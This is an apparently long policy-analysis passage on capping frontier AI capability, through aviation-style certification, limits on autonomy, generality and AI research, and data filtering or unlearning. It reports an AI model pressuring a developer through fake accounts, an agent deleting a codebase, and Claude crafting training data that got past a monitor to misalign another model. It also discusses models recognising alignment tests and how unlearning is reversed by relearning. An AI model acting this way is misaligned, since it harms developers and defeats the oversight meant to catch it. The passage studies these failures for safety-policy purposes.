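Regulators also depend on industry to write detailed standards, as it did with DO-178C. The planned equivalent for machine learning is a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee writing it was formed in 2019. In August 2025, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which run the committee, gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Even if the committee meets that date, the standard will have taken about seven years.

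The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is at an earlier stage. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024, sets out principles and plans but no requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the FAA said the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) notes that the FAA gave no dates, whereas EASA's roadmap foresaw fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA separates AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, because engineers can assure only AI that has finished learning at the design stage.

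### ACAS Xu: what engineers proved about a small network

The most closely studied learned component in aviation is a set of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft, calculated the best advice for each situation and stored the results in a table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to approximate it, using about 3 MB in total.

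Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft come too close vertically.

The paper on *Reluplex*, the verification tool described earlier, lists ten properties that the networks should have. One is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not report that the way is clear. Some of the networks failed some of the properties, and *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) later found the same. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) looked for regions of input in which the network's advice never changes to a wrong answer.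 It proved 125 regions safe against every wrong answer and 52 more safe against particular ones.

All these proofs cover one piece of advice in one situation. Avoiding a collision takes a sequence in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, and the network gives advice again for the new situation. To verify the whole loop, engineers calculate every position the two aircraft could reach from a set of starting points and check that none is a near collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) does this for two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu.

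Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the loop for the early ACAS Xu networks. They worked backwards from collisions and found that some could follow from an acceptable starting point. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the networks. The earlier proofs were still correct, but they covered something narrower than safety. This was also an easy case by the standards of AI, because the table already held the intended answers.

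#### Putting a certified component around a learned one

When engineers can't prove a learned component safe, they can sometimes surround it with conventional software that they can certify. They need a backup controller and a set of states, R, from which the backup can always keep the aircraft safe. A monitor then checks each piece of advice before the aircraft follows it. If x is the present state, u the advice and F(x, u) the set of states that could come next, the monitor accepts the advice only if

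F(x, u) ⊆ R

A monitor accepts the network's advice only if the next step keeps the aircraft within a set of safe states that the backup controller never leaves. Otherwise the backup takes over. An aircraft that starts in this set therefore stays there whatever the network advises. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the backup and the model of how the aircraft moves, so the network needs much less evidence. In the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, for example, designers could keep the original lookup table for situations where the networks fail verification and use the networks everywhere else, though this would lose some of the memory savings.

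EASA's 2024 guidance restricts such designs. Engineers can't lower the assurance level of items inside the part that contains the model, so any relief has to come from the design of the wider system. The method also works only if somebody can calculate R. Engineers can do that for two aircraft because they know how aircraft move, but nobody has equations for what happens after a language model gives advice or writes code.

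### How well the analogy holds

The case for the analogy is that EASA has raised the limit in steps. Its first concept paper, in December 2021, covered only Level 1. The second added Level 2, and the draft third adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. According to mefby, the draft would also lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could gather evidence by running a system in "shadow operations". EASA would be unlikely to write these provisions if it wanted a permanent halt.

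So far, though, EASA has mostly extended its guidance to more kinds of systems rather than approving them. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first approvals to be for runway-overrun alerts and then for detecting other aircraft. EASA's September paper describes uses that people are exploring and names no approved cockpit system. Conventional automation is better evidence that useful systems can fly under such a limit. Autopilots, automatic landing and computerised flight controls all went through the same process, in which the severity of a possible failure determines the evidence required.

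Aviation also has a regulator with a veto. Every manufacturer that wants to sell aircraft in Europe needs EASA's approval, so those that comply don't lose business to less careful rivals. Under the commitments made in Seoul, AI companies judge for themselves whether their systems are safe enough. A veto can still fail if the regulator accepts a wrong estimate of how severe a failure would be. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counter an unwanted activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, and rated that failure below catastrophic. Such activations contributed to two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, that killed 346 people.

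Authorities around the world then grounded the aircraft, investigators established the causes, and Boeing changed the design. The aviation industry learned much of what it knows this way, because even a terrible accident is confined to one place and leaves wreckage and recordings. Some AI failures are also contained and leave evidence, including the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. But a cap on frontier AI is mainly meant to prevent failures that might spread or be irreversible, and developers can't plan to learn from those afterwards.

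A general-purpose model has no natural operating domain either. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers, each within a known range, while a chatbot accepts any text. A developer could restrict a model to one job and test it there, much as EASA would allow a language model in a minor role. But that restriction would have to withstand attack. Pilots may fly into unexpected weather by accident, but people who want to misuse a model deliberately search for inputs its testers missed.

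Aviation's assurance methods for machine learning have also developed slowly. About 27 months passed between EASA's first concept paper and its second, and another 27 before the draft of the third. AI developers release new models every few months. If assurance for frontier models improved only as fast as it has in aviation, a cap would hold back several generations of models at a time.

The most important difference from a capability cap is that EASA restricts the job and authority a learned component may have, but not what the component is capable of. EASA may not even require approval of a software tool if people fully and independently verify the tool's output. It also doesn't stop anyone from training a network for a level A function, because an uncertified aircraft part is harmless on a test bench. A frontier model may be harmful even during testing, because thieves can steal its weights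 and it can act on real systems. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for limits on release and permitted tasks, but a poor one for limits on training.

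## Which property to limit: autonomy, generality or use in AI research

EASA limits the job and the authority of a learned component. A rule for frontier AI could do the same, limit the range of tasks one system can handle, or keep AI systems from helping to build their successors. Each rule would forbid different systems. A self-driving car has high autonomy but low generality, while a chatbot without tools can handle many tasks but has little autonomy. A system that only designs better AI chips might have little of either and still speed up the development of dangerous systems.

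### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, where "intelligent" means competent at cognitive tasks. Humans combine all three properties, so a machine that did too could replace people outright instead of helping them.

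A system counts as strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without significant oversight, or "can easily be made to" do so. It is strong in generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best (for a general system, across a broad range of tasks). By these definitions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4 only in generality. The requirements rise with the number of strong properties:

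| Tier | Systems covered | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
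| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees the risk limit, and proof of controllability, cybersecurity, alignment with human values, resistance to misuse and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Any system above Aguirre's compute limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Since regulation takes years, Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of a system with all three properties would pay for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault. Ordinary liability would apply instead if they showed that the system was weak, narrow or passive.

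Aguirre uses the term "tool AI" for systems that people can control and that stay out of the triple overlap. Engineers could combine several limited components into a system that is general and capable as a whole, as long as people can follow what each part does. Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are inherently safe. If a tool acts by itself, its developer should offer a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe the number. The 3/n rule shows how hard it is to obtain such numbers by testing.

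The tiers resemble aviation's assurance levels, but aviation starts from the severity of a failure, which a count of properties can miss. A narrow, passive system with expert knowledge of viruses would fall into RT-1 even though it might help someone kill a great many people. Aguirre recognises this and would move such a system to a higher tier.

### Autonomy depends on the deployment

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. It defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At the next three, the user is first a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver. At the highest, the user is an observer, who can read the logs and switch the agent off but has no other control. The same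 model with the same tools could handle the same request at any of these levels.

Usage data suggest that an agent's autonomy depends on more than the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, whereas it should have come in jumps if autonomy depended only on the model.

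A regulator therefore can't certify a level of autonomy by testing the model alone. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer who changed any of these would have to renew the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help and then add help until it passed the test. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* offers a cheaper method, which scores the code used to run the agent without running the agent itself.

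Even an accurate autonomy level may be a poor measure of danger. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs none, if the user always clicks. However, experienced users of Anthropic's agent interrupted it more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and advises governments against requiring approval for every action. But Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and experienced users may have interrupted more because their tasks were harder.

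#### Keeping a general model as a tool

Users can turn a language model into an agent by adding software that carries out its suggestions, reports the results and asks what to do next. Aguirre nevertheless lists GPT-4 as weak in autonomy, presumably because it did badly at long tasks even with such software. That reason no longer applies to frontier models. In UK AISI's test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer. A model that can do this is strong in autonomy under the "can easily be made to" clause, even if the company that makes it sells it as a chatbot. It therefore belongs in RT-3, and few general models of expert ability still fit in RT-2.

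Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing one property tends to raise the others, and suggests two ways to resist this. Developers could train models with weak planning ability, or build "oracles" that avoid questions about what action to take. Weak planning ability would make a model worse at much of what people want from it. The limit on oracles seems easy to get round, since a user can disguise a request for the next action as a request for information.

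A developer that keeps the weights can restrict tools and cut off customers, but it may not know when to do so. Many customers call Claude from their own software, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link their separate requests into sessions. It often can't tell whether a request belongs to a conversation or to an agent that has been running for hours. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't control the software that others build around the model.

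#### What people lose without autonomy

Aguirre gives the example of a 20-step task in which each step is 97% reliable. The chance of completing it correctly is only about half:

0.97<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.54

If a person who approves each step catches half the errors, the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises to 0.985<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.74. For an agent that is 99.9% reliable at each step, the same checking raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. Step-by-step approval therefore brings less benefit for the same effort as agents become more reliable. But this calculation treats all errors alike, and one disastrous error can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Bengio and colleagues recount that an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025.

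An approval rule would also burden complex work most. In Anthropic's sample, people were involved in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions looks more promising, because only 0.8% of the actions in the sample appeared irreversible. However, that figure relies on Claude's own classification, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably know which of its actions are consequential.

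Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases will take longer without fully autonomous general systems, and calls this "a real cost". The argument for waiting is that people can still get the benefits later, but may not be able to recover from a mistake. This is less persuasive for those who would die in the meantime, so Carlsmith's comparison of the annual death toll with the risk that a year's delay removes is relevant here too.

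### Generality and bounded AI

A limit on generality is most stable when it is part of the system's design. AlphaFold can't write text, and the ACAS Xu networks take only five numbers as input. Training a system for a single task is not enough to keep it narrow, because language models acquired a very wide range of skills by learning to predict text. Some narrow jobs also seem to need broad knowledge. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected partly because safe driving depends on understanding many things besides roads. There is also no accepted scale for generality. Aguirre defines it in words and by example, which might settle easy cases but not a dispute over whether a large model that a company has specialised for law counts as general.

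Bounded AI is a proposal to limit a system's whole profile of abilities instead of one property. Designers would look for a profile high enough in some areas to be useful, but too low in others for the system to cause a catastrophe or resist a shutdown. For example, a drug-design system might have extensive knowledge of chemistry and almost none of politics or persuasion. If the designers are less sure of the upper bounds, they have to be surer that people would notice trouble in time and could stop the system. The proposal is close to a cap at the certifiable level, because a system counts as bounded only if somebody can justify the bounds.

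The main weakness of bounded AI is that it needs upper bounds on many abilities at once. Capability tests set lower bounds much more easily than upper ones, as Barnett and Thiergart argued. Abilities also tend to rise together. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a suggestion by UK AISI that skill at cyberattacks may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, designers can't easily build a model that is good at coding but bad at cyberattacks. They could remove knowledge of a single dangerous subject, but the model would keep its other abilities.

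In some fields, such as medical research and automated AI safety research, the useful ability and the dangerous one are nearly the same. Safety research, for example, requires much of the skill needed to build stronger AI. People can also combine bounded components into a system whose abilities nobody has bounded. Supporters of bounded AI can answer that many valuable jobs, such as predicting protein structures, avoid these problems. Bounded AI is therefore a good plan for those jobs, but it doesn't yet provide a way to certify a general-purpose model.

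### Limiting AI research first

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill called for "more surgical" limits that apply first to the ability to do AI research. The argument appears in Forethought's work-in-progress note *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. MacAskill expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all the work of machine-learning research and chip design. Developers could then move quickly from systems that are easy to control to ones that may not be. Governments would have little time to respond, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. In terms of the cap, C(t) would rise faster than anyone could raise A(t).

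Under the proposal, only an international project could train systems that exceed a compute threshold and are designed to automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build frontier systems for other purposes. Governments would encourage the most helpful of these, including AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation. Auditors would test large models during training, and supervisors from the project might work inside the companies. Training runs this large are so expensive that the rules would apply to only a handful of companies.

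Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR also attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and was about to sell shares to the public. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports Forethought's concern but makes the remedy harder to apply, because coding is also one of the main things customers pay for.

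Politicians have taken up a similar idea. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned US bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) calls for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. But Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development, and a reader of the Forethought note objected that they saw no clear line. MacAskill answers that fraud is illegal although no law lists every kind. That is reasonable for a few closely supervised companies, but courts have worked out what fraud is over centuries of cases, and recursive self-improvement has no such case history.

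Research ability is easier to measure than generality. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists benchmarks that range from fixing software bugs to reproducing published research papers. It also quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold, which a model reaches if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have helped in 2024. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model carries out research that somebody else has planned. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 15 participants distinguished having research ideas from implementing experiments. A model that is poor at ideas can still speed up research a great deal by doing the engineering, so a limit that applies only at full automation would take effect late.

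The note acknowledges that the limit might miss a dangerous capability, and that outsiders might add a forbidden one by fine-tuning a permitted model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that an AI with no clearly threatening capabilities could still contribute to research in general, and a country could use the results to overpower its rivals. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would need to restrict human researchers before AI systems could do the research themselves, because the restrictions would be far less effective afterward.

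### One coding model under three limits

Three limits could apply to a model that writes and tests code as well as a good professional engineer. The autonomy limit would require a person to approve each step, the generality limit would allow only software work, and the research limit would forbid any use in developing AI.

| Use of the model | Autonomy limit | Generality limit | AI research limit |
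|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests changes to a bank's app, which a programmer approves one by one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fixes the app's bugs overnight, unattended | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Also drafts contracts, with staff approving each step | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Writes training code for an AI company, with a researcher approving each change | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
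| Runs training experiments for that company, unattended | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

The generality limit does worst here, because a model that handles only code counts as narrow but can still write programs for almost any purpose, including training another AI. Aguirre's tiers are stricter than a simple limit on generality. A code-only model that works unattended would need an RT-2 safety case because it is strong in both autonomy and intelligence, and a general model that did the same work would fall into RT-3.

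The last column assumes a ban on use in AI research. Forethought would restrict the ability to do that research, which might rule out every row, since an engineer who can improve a bank's app has most of the skills needed to write training code. *iCoder-27B* (2026) shows how closely coding and AI research are linked. Its developers set the objectives, checks and permissions for building a coding model, and an AI agent chose the data, the rewards and when to move to the next stage of training.

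A ban on using models for AI research wouldn't affect the bank, but it depends on AI companies obeying it in work that outsiders rarely see. Other groups could also use the model for AI research, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that testing ideas at scale takes a lot of compute, which makes the work easier to detect. A milder version would make companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Unattended AI research is the only use in the table that two of the limits forbid. A cap could start there with little effect on ordinary customers, though AI companies would lose some of the speed they now gain from their own models.

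## Removing dangerous knowledge instead of limiting general ability

A limit on autonomy or generality rules out a lot of harmless work in order to prevent a few dangerous uses. A targeted cap leaves a model's general ability alone and withholds the knowledge that one kind of catastrophe requires, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. It replaces the single rule C(t) ≤ A(t) with a separate rule for each hazard h:

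C<sub>h</sub>(t) ≤ A<sub>h</sub>(t)

A company could then build a model with any level of skill in law or mathematics, as long as the model's biological weapons capability stayed below the certifiable level.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model could make certification easier. Anthropic now has to rely on safeguards to keep its models from helping people make known biological weapons. If a model had never learned the relevant biology, its developer could again argue that the model is unable to help. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

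### Ways to withhold knowledge

The simplest method is to filter the data before pre-training. A classifier, usually a small model that recognises a topic, scores each document for dangerous content. The developer discards every document above a chosen score and trains the model on the rest. Lowering that cut-off removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

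In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model further so that dangerous text no longer produces its usual pattern of activity inside the network, while other text still does. One common method, RMU, pushes this activity towards a random pattern when the model processes dangerous text. Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, and developers can use it on hazards they discover late. But the knowledge may remain in the weights and only become harder to reach.

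Shilov and colleagues instead confine the knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a few units in every layer (64 out of 4,096 in one experiment).
2. Text labelled as dangerous changes only the reserved units.
3. For some of the text known to be harmless, the developer switches the reserved units off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
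4. All other text trains the whole network in the normal way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero.

This method tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved units have begun to specialise, unlabelled dangerous text mostly changes them too. In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish, with 144 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the Spanish left unlabelled, and then removed the units reserved for Spanish. The remaining network had learned only as much from the unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 1 million tokens.

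Databases could also restrict access to sensitive biological data. To protect the people who gave samples, some collections of human genetic data already require researchers to apply and explain their purpose. Similar rules would do little about pathogen genomes that people have already downloaded, but they could do more to limit access to new data, such as measurements of how changes in a virus affect its spread. Filtering works only if each developer chooses to do it, whereas a restriction at the source also affects careless developers.

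### How well filtering works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). To build a filter for hazardous biology, they used another model to extract keywords from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of these keywords and went straight into the training set. The strictest filter discarded all the others. In a weaker version, a classifier readmitted about half of the flagged documents in the final stage of training. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

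O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that never shows the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. In the multiple-choice format, circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, suppressed the knowledge slightly more than filtering did. Filtering did not lower scores on unrelated subjects.

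When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times more than the best post-training protections. Circuit breaking also wore off when the researchers fine-tuned a model for a harmless purpose, but filtering did not.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain, since the research collection and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering and data restrictions work best together, because restrictions would make it harder to collect the material a filtered model lacks.

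Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Its accuracy on weapons-related questions was 30.8%, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. They describe this as a 33% reduction because filtering removed a third of the score above chance:

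(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained, and scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* may have worked better partly because it deliberately removed too much.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well on test documents and still make a poor filter. One classifier was the best at telling dangerous documents from harmless ones in an AI-written test set. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the unfiltered model. Anyone certifying a filtered model would therefore need to test the model as well as the filter.

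Filtering individual tokens can remove much more knowledge than filtering whole documents, since a harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested both methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge instead. They measured how much filtering slowed medical learning by dividing the compute used to train a filtered model by the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, this ratio was about 30 after filtering documents and over 7,000 after removing tokens. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and were slightly worse than unfiltered models at biology but no worse at unrelated subjects.

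Even 7,000 may not be enough for a frontier model. If the same factor applied to a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, its medical knowledge would match that of an unfiltered model trained with

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 7,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

At the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, that is a model with about 11 billion parameters, six times larger than any in the experiment. This may be too pessimistic, because the slowdown grew with model size.

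Filtering doesn't seem to make other safeguards harder to add. After the same refusal training, one of Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This suggests that a model can learn to recognise questions it should refuse even when their subject has been filtered from its training data.

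Developers of biological models have tried filtering too. The Arc Institute and its partners trained Evo 2 (2025), a model of DNA sequences, without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. As intended, the model predicted such viruses poorly. Other researchers later found that fine-tuning restored some of the missing ability, so leaving out the data delayed misuse of this open-weight model but could not rule it out.

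It is hard to tell how much commercial developers filter. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and explicit content and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for future work.

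### Whether removed knowledge comes back

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have lost, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights.

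A model takes longer to acquire knowledge it never learned than to relearn knowledge removed by unlearning. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, removed biology in several ways, and measured how much biology text each model then needed to reach the level of an ordinary one. A model that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed 13 million tokens, while one trained without biology articles needed 85 million. Confining biology to removable units raised this to 92 million, as did a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Confinement preserved more knowledge of those other subjects than the stricter filter did, but made training about 5% less efficient.

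Researchers improved both approaches in 2026. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Their method changes minor components instead and resists relearning better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that deliberately make the model worse at predicting medical text. After this training, a 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they added inaccurate biology documents to the training data, which often raised their filtered models' scores.

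All these results measure how long it takes to restore the knowledge. Anyone basing a safety case on them would have to specify how much computing power, expertise and data the expected attackers have. The results are stronger evidence for a model whose weights stay secret, because attackers can't fine-tune it freely. Resistance to fine-tuning also helps with the weakness of inability arguments described earlier, because testers who retrain a model and still can't bring out a skill have more reason to believe the model lacks it.

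### Supplied documents and reasoning

A model can use a fact without having stored it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model can also gain a missing capability by searching online. An inability argument for a filtered model therefore has to cover its tools and the documents users might give it.

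O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find a dangerous document, a person could find it without the model. That is partly right, but a person who finds a technical paper may not understand it, and a capable model can explain it and correct the reader's mistakes. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack.

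Whether a model could work out missing knowledge by reasoning depends on where that knowledge comes from. Some of it follows from principles in ordinary textbooks, and no filter can block it without removing the textbooks too. Other facts, such as how a particular mutation affects a virus in animals, come only from experiments. Reasoning can't supply those facts, though it may reduce the number of experiments someone has to run.

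The filtering experiments offer little evidence on this point, because even a model with 6.9 billion parameters is a weak reasoner by frontier standards. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering might become more effective as models grow, but less effective once they can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. They think monitoring could help compensate, because a model working through unfamiliar material in writing gives monitors more to catch. That helps only while the written reasoning remains readable and honest, and UK AISI found in December that the conditions for this kind of monitoring were weakening.

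Labelling is also harder for the developer of the most capable model, who has no stronger model to label the data. Rathi and Radford's labels came from AI models far more capable than the ones they trained. They found that even a small increase in labelling errors made an accurate filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding more text, but this makes the model worse at everything else.

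### Hacking and ordinary programming

Targeted removal is much less promising for cyberattacks. Knowledge of pathogens is concentrated in a small share of documents, and most users never need it. Finding a security flaw requires the same skills as finding any other bug: reading code, working out what it does and noticing where it could go wrong. A developer could filter out accounts of known attacks, but a good programmer can find new flaws without them. The people who defend computer systems also need those accounts.

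The studies by O'Brien, Chen, and Rathi and their colleagues all removed biology, medicine or weapons knowledge, so their success is little evidence that the approach would work for hacking. Even medical knowledge was hard to separate completely, since removing it slightly weakened the models' grasp of biology. Removing knowledge of cyberattacks would mean separating it from closely related programming knowledge, and the skills behind AI research are no easier to isolate.

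### A model with aims of its own

A misaligned model would be somewhat less dangerous if it knew nothing about pathogens. It could still break into computers and mislead its operators, and with internet access it could look up what it didn't know.

Filtering might help more if it changed how a model behaves. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford suggest also removing material about tests for such behaviour. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on measuring how much of this material popular datasets contain. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that models may even acquire misaligned tendencies from the many texts that depict misaligned AI. A model that had never read about alignment tests might recognise them less often, which would make its good behaviour in them better evidence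 of alignment. But a capable model may notice an artificial situation without having read about one, and a model with these gaps would be less useful for safety research.

There is also some evidence that filtering works less well on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that models learn a precise scientific fact from a few documents, which a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

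An October 2026 experiment at Anthropic shows that screening training data can fail badly at keeping out harmful tendencies. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data and make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor and, given enough attempts, it succeeded.

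The researchers designed the contest to favour the attacker, Anthropic has other defences besides this monitor, and ordinary web pages are not optimised to corrupt a model. The finding is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model's dispositions by inspecting its training data. A filter can look for the facts that a document must contain to teach someone to make a weapon, but a document can make a model less trustworthy without containing anything recognisably dangerous.

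### Where a general cap is still needed

A targeted cap works best when the danger depends on specialised facts that few people need and that nobody can easily deduce. Biological weapons are the best candidate by that standard.

| Hazard | What the danger mainly depends on | Cap that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making dangerous pathogens | Specialised facts, many of them from experiments | Targeted, with controls on tools and supplied documents |
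| Cyberattacks | Skill at reading and writing code | General |
| Automated AI research | Programming and judgement about experiments | General |
| Harmful actions by a misaligned model | The model's dispositions and its ability to plan | General |

Even for pathogens, a targeted cap hinders useful work, because developing vaccines requires some of the same knowledge as making weapons. Shilov and colleagues' method could avoid this problem, because one training run produces a full version for trusted users and a reduced version for everyone else. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could instead train a filtered model and later add the missing material for approved users. In both cases thieves could steal the full version's weights, so only a cap on release protects the public.

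A targeted cap also requires the developer to identify the hazard before training. If someone discovers a new hazard afterwards, the developer has to retrain the model or use unlearning, which is much easier to reverse than retraining. A general cap gives some protection against hazards that nobody has identified.

Under a targeted cap, a model still has to satisfy the rule for every hazard, so the strictest rule limits its overall capability. Removing knowledge of pathogens allows a more capable model only if biology set that limit. If the evidence about cyberattacks or misalignment is sufficient only up to a lower level of capability than the evidence about biology, even a perfect biology filter would leave the general limit unchanged.

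## Predicting a model's capabilities before it is trained

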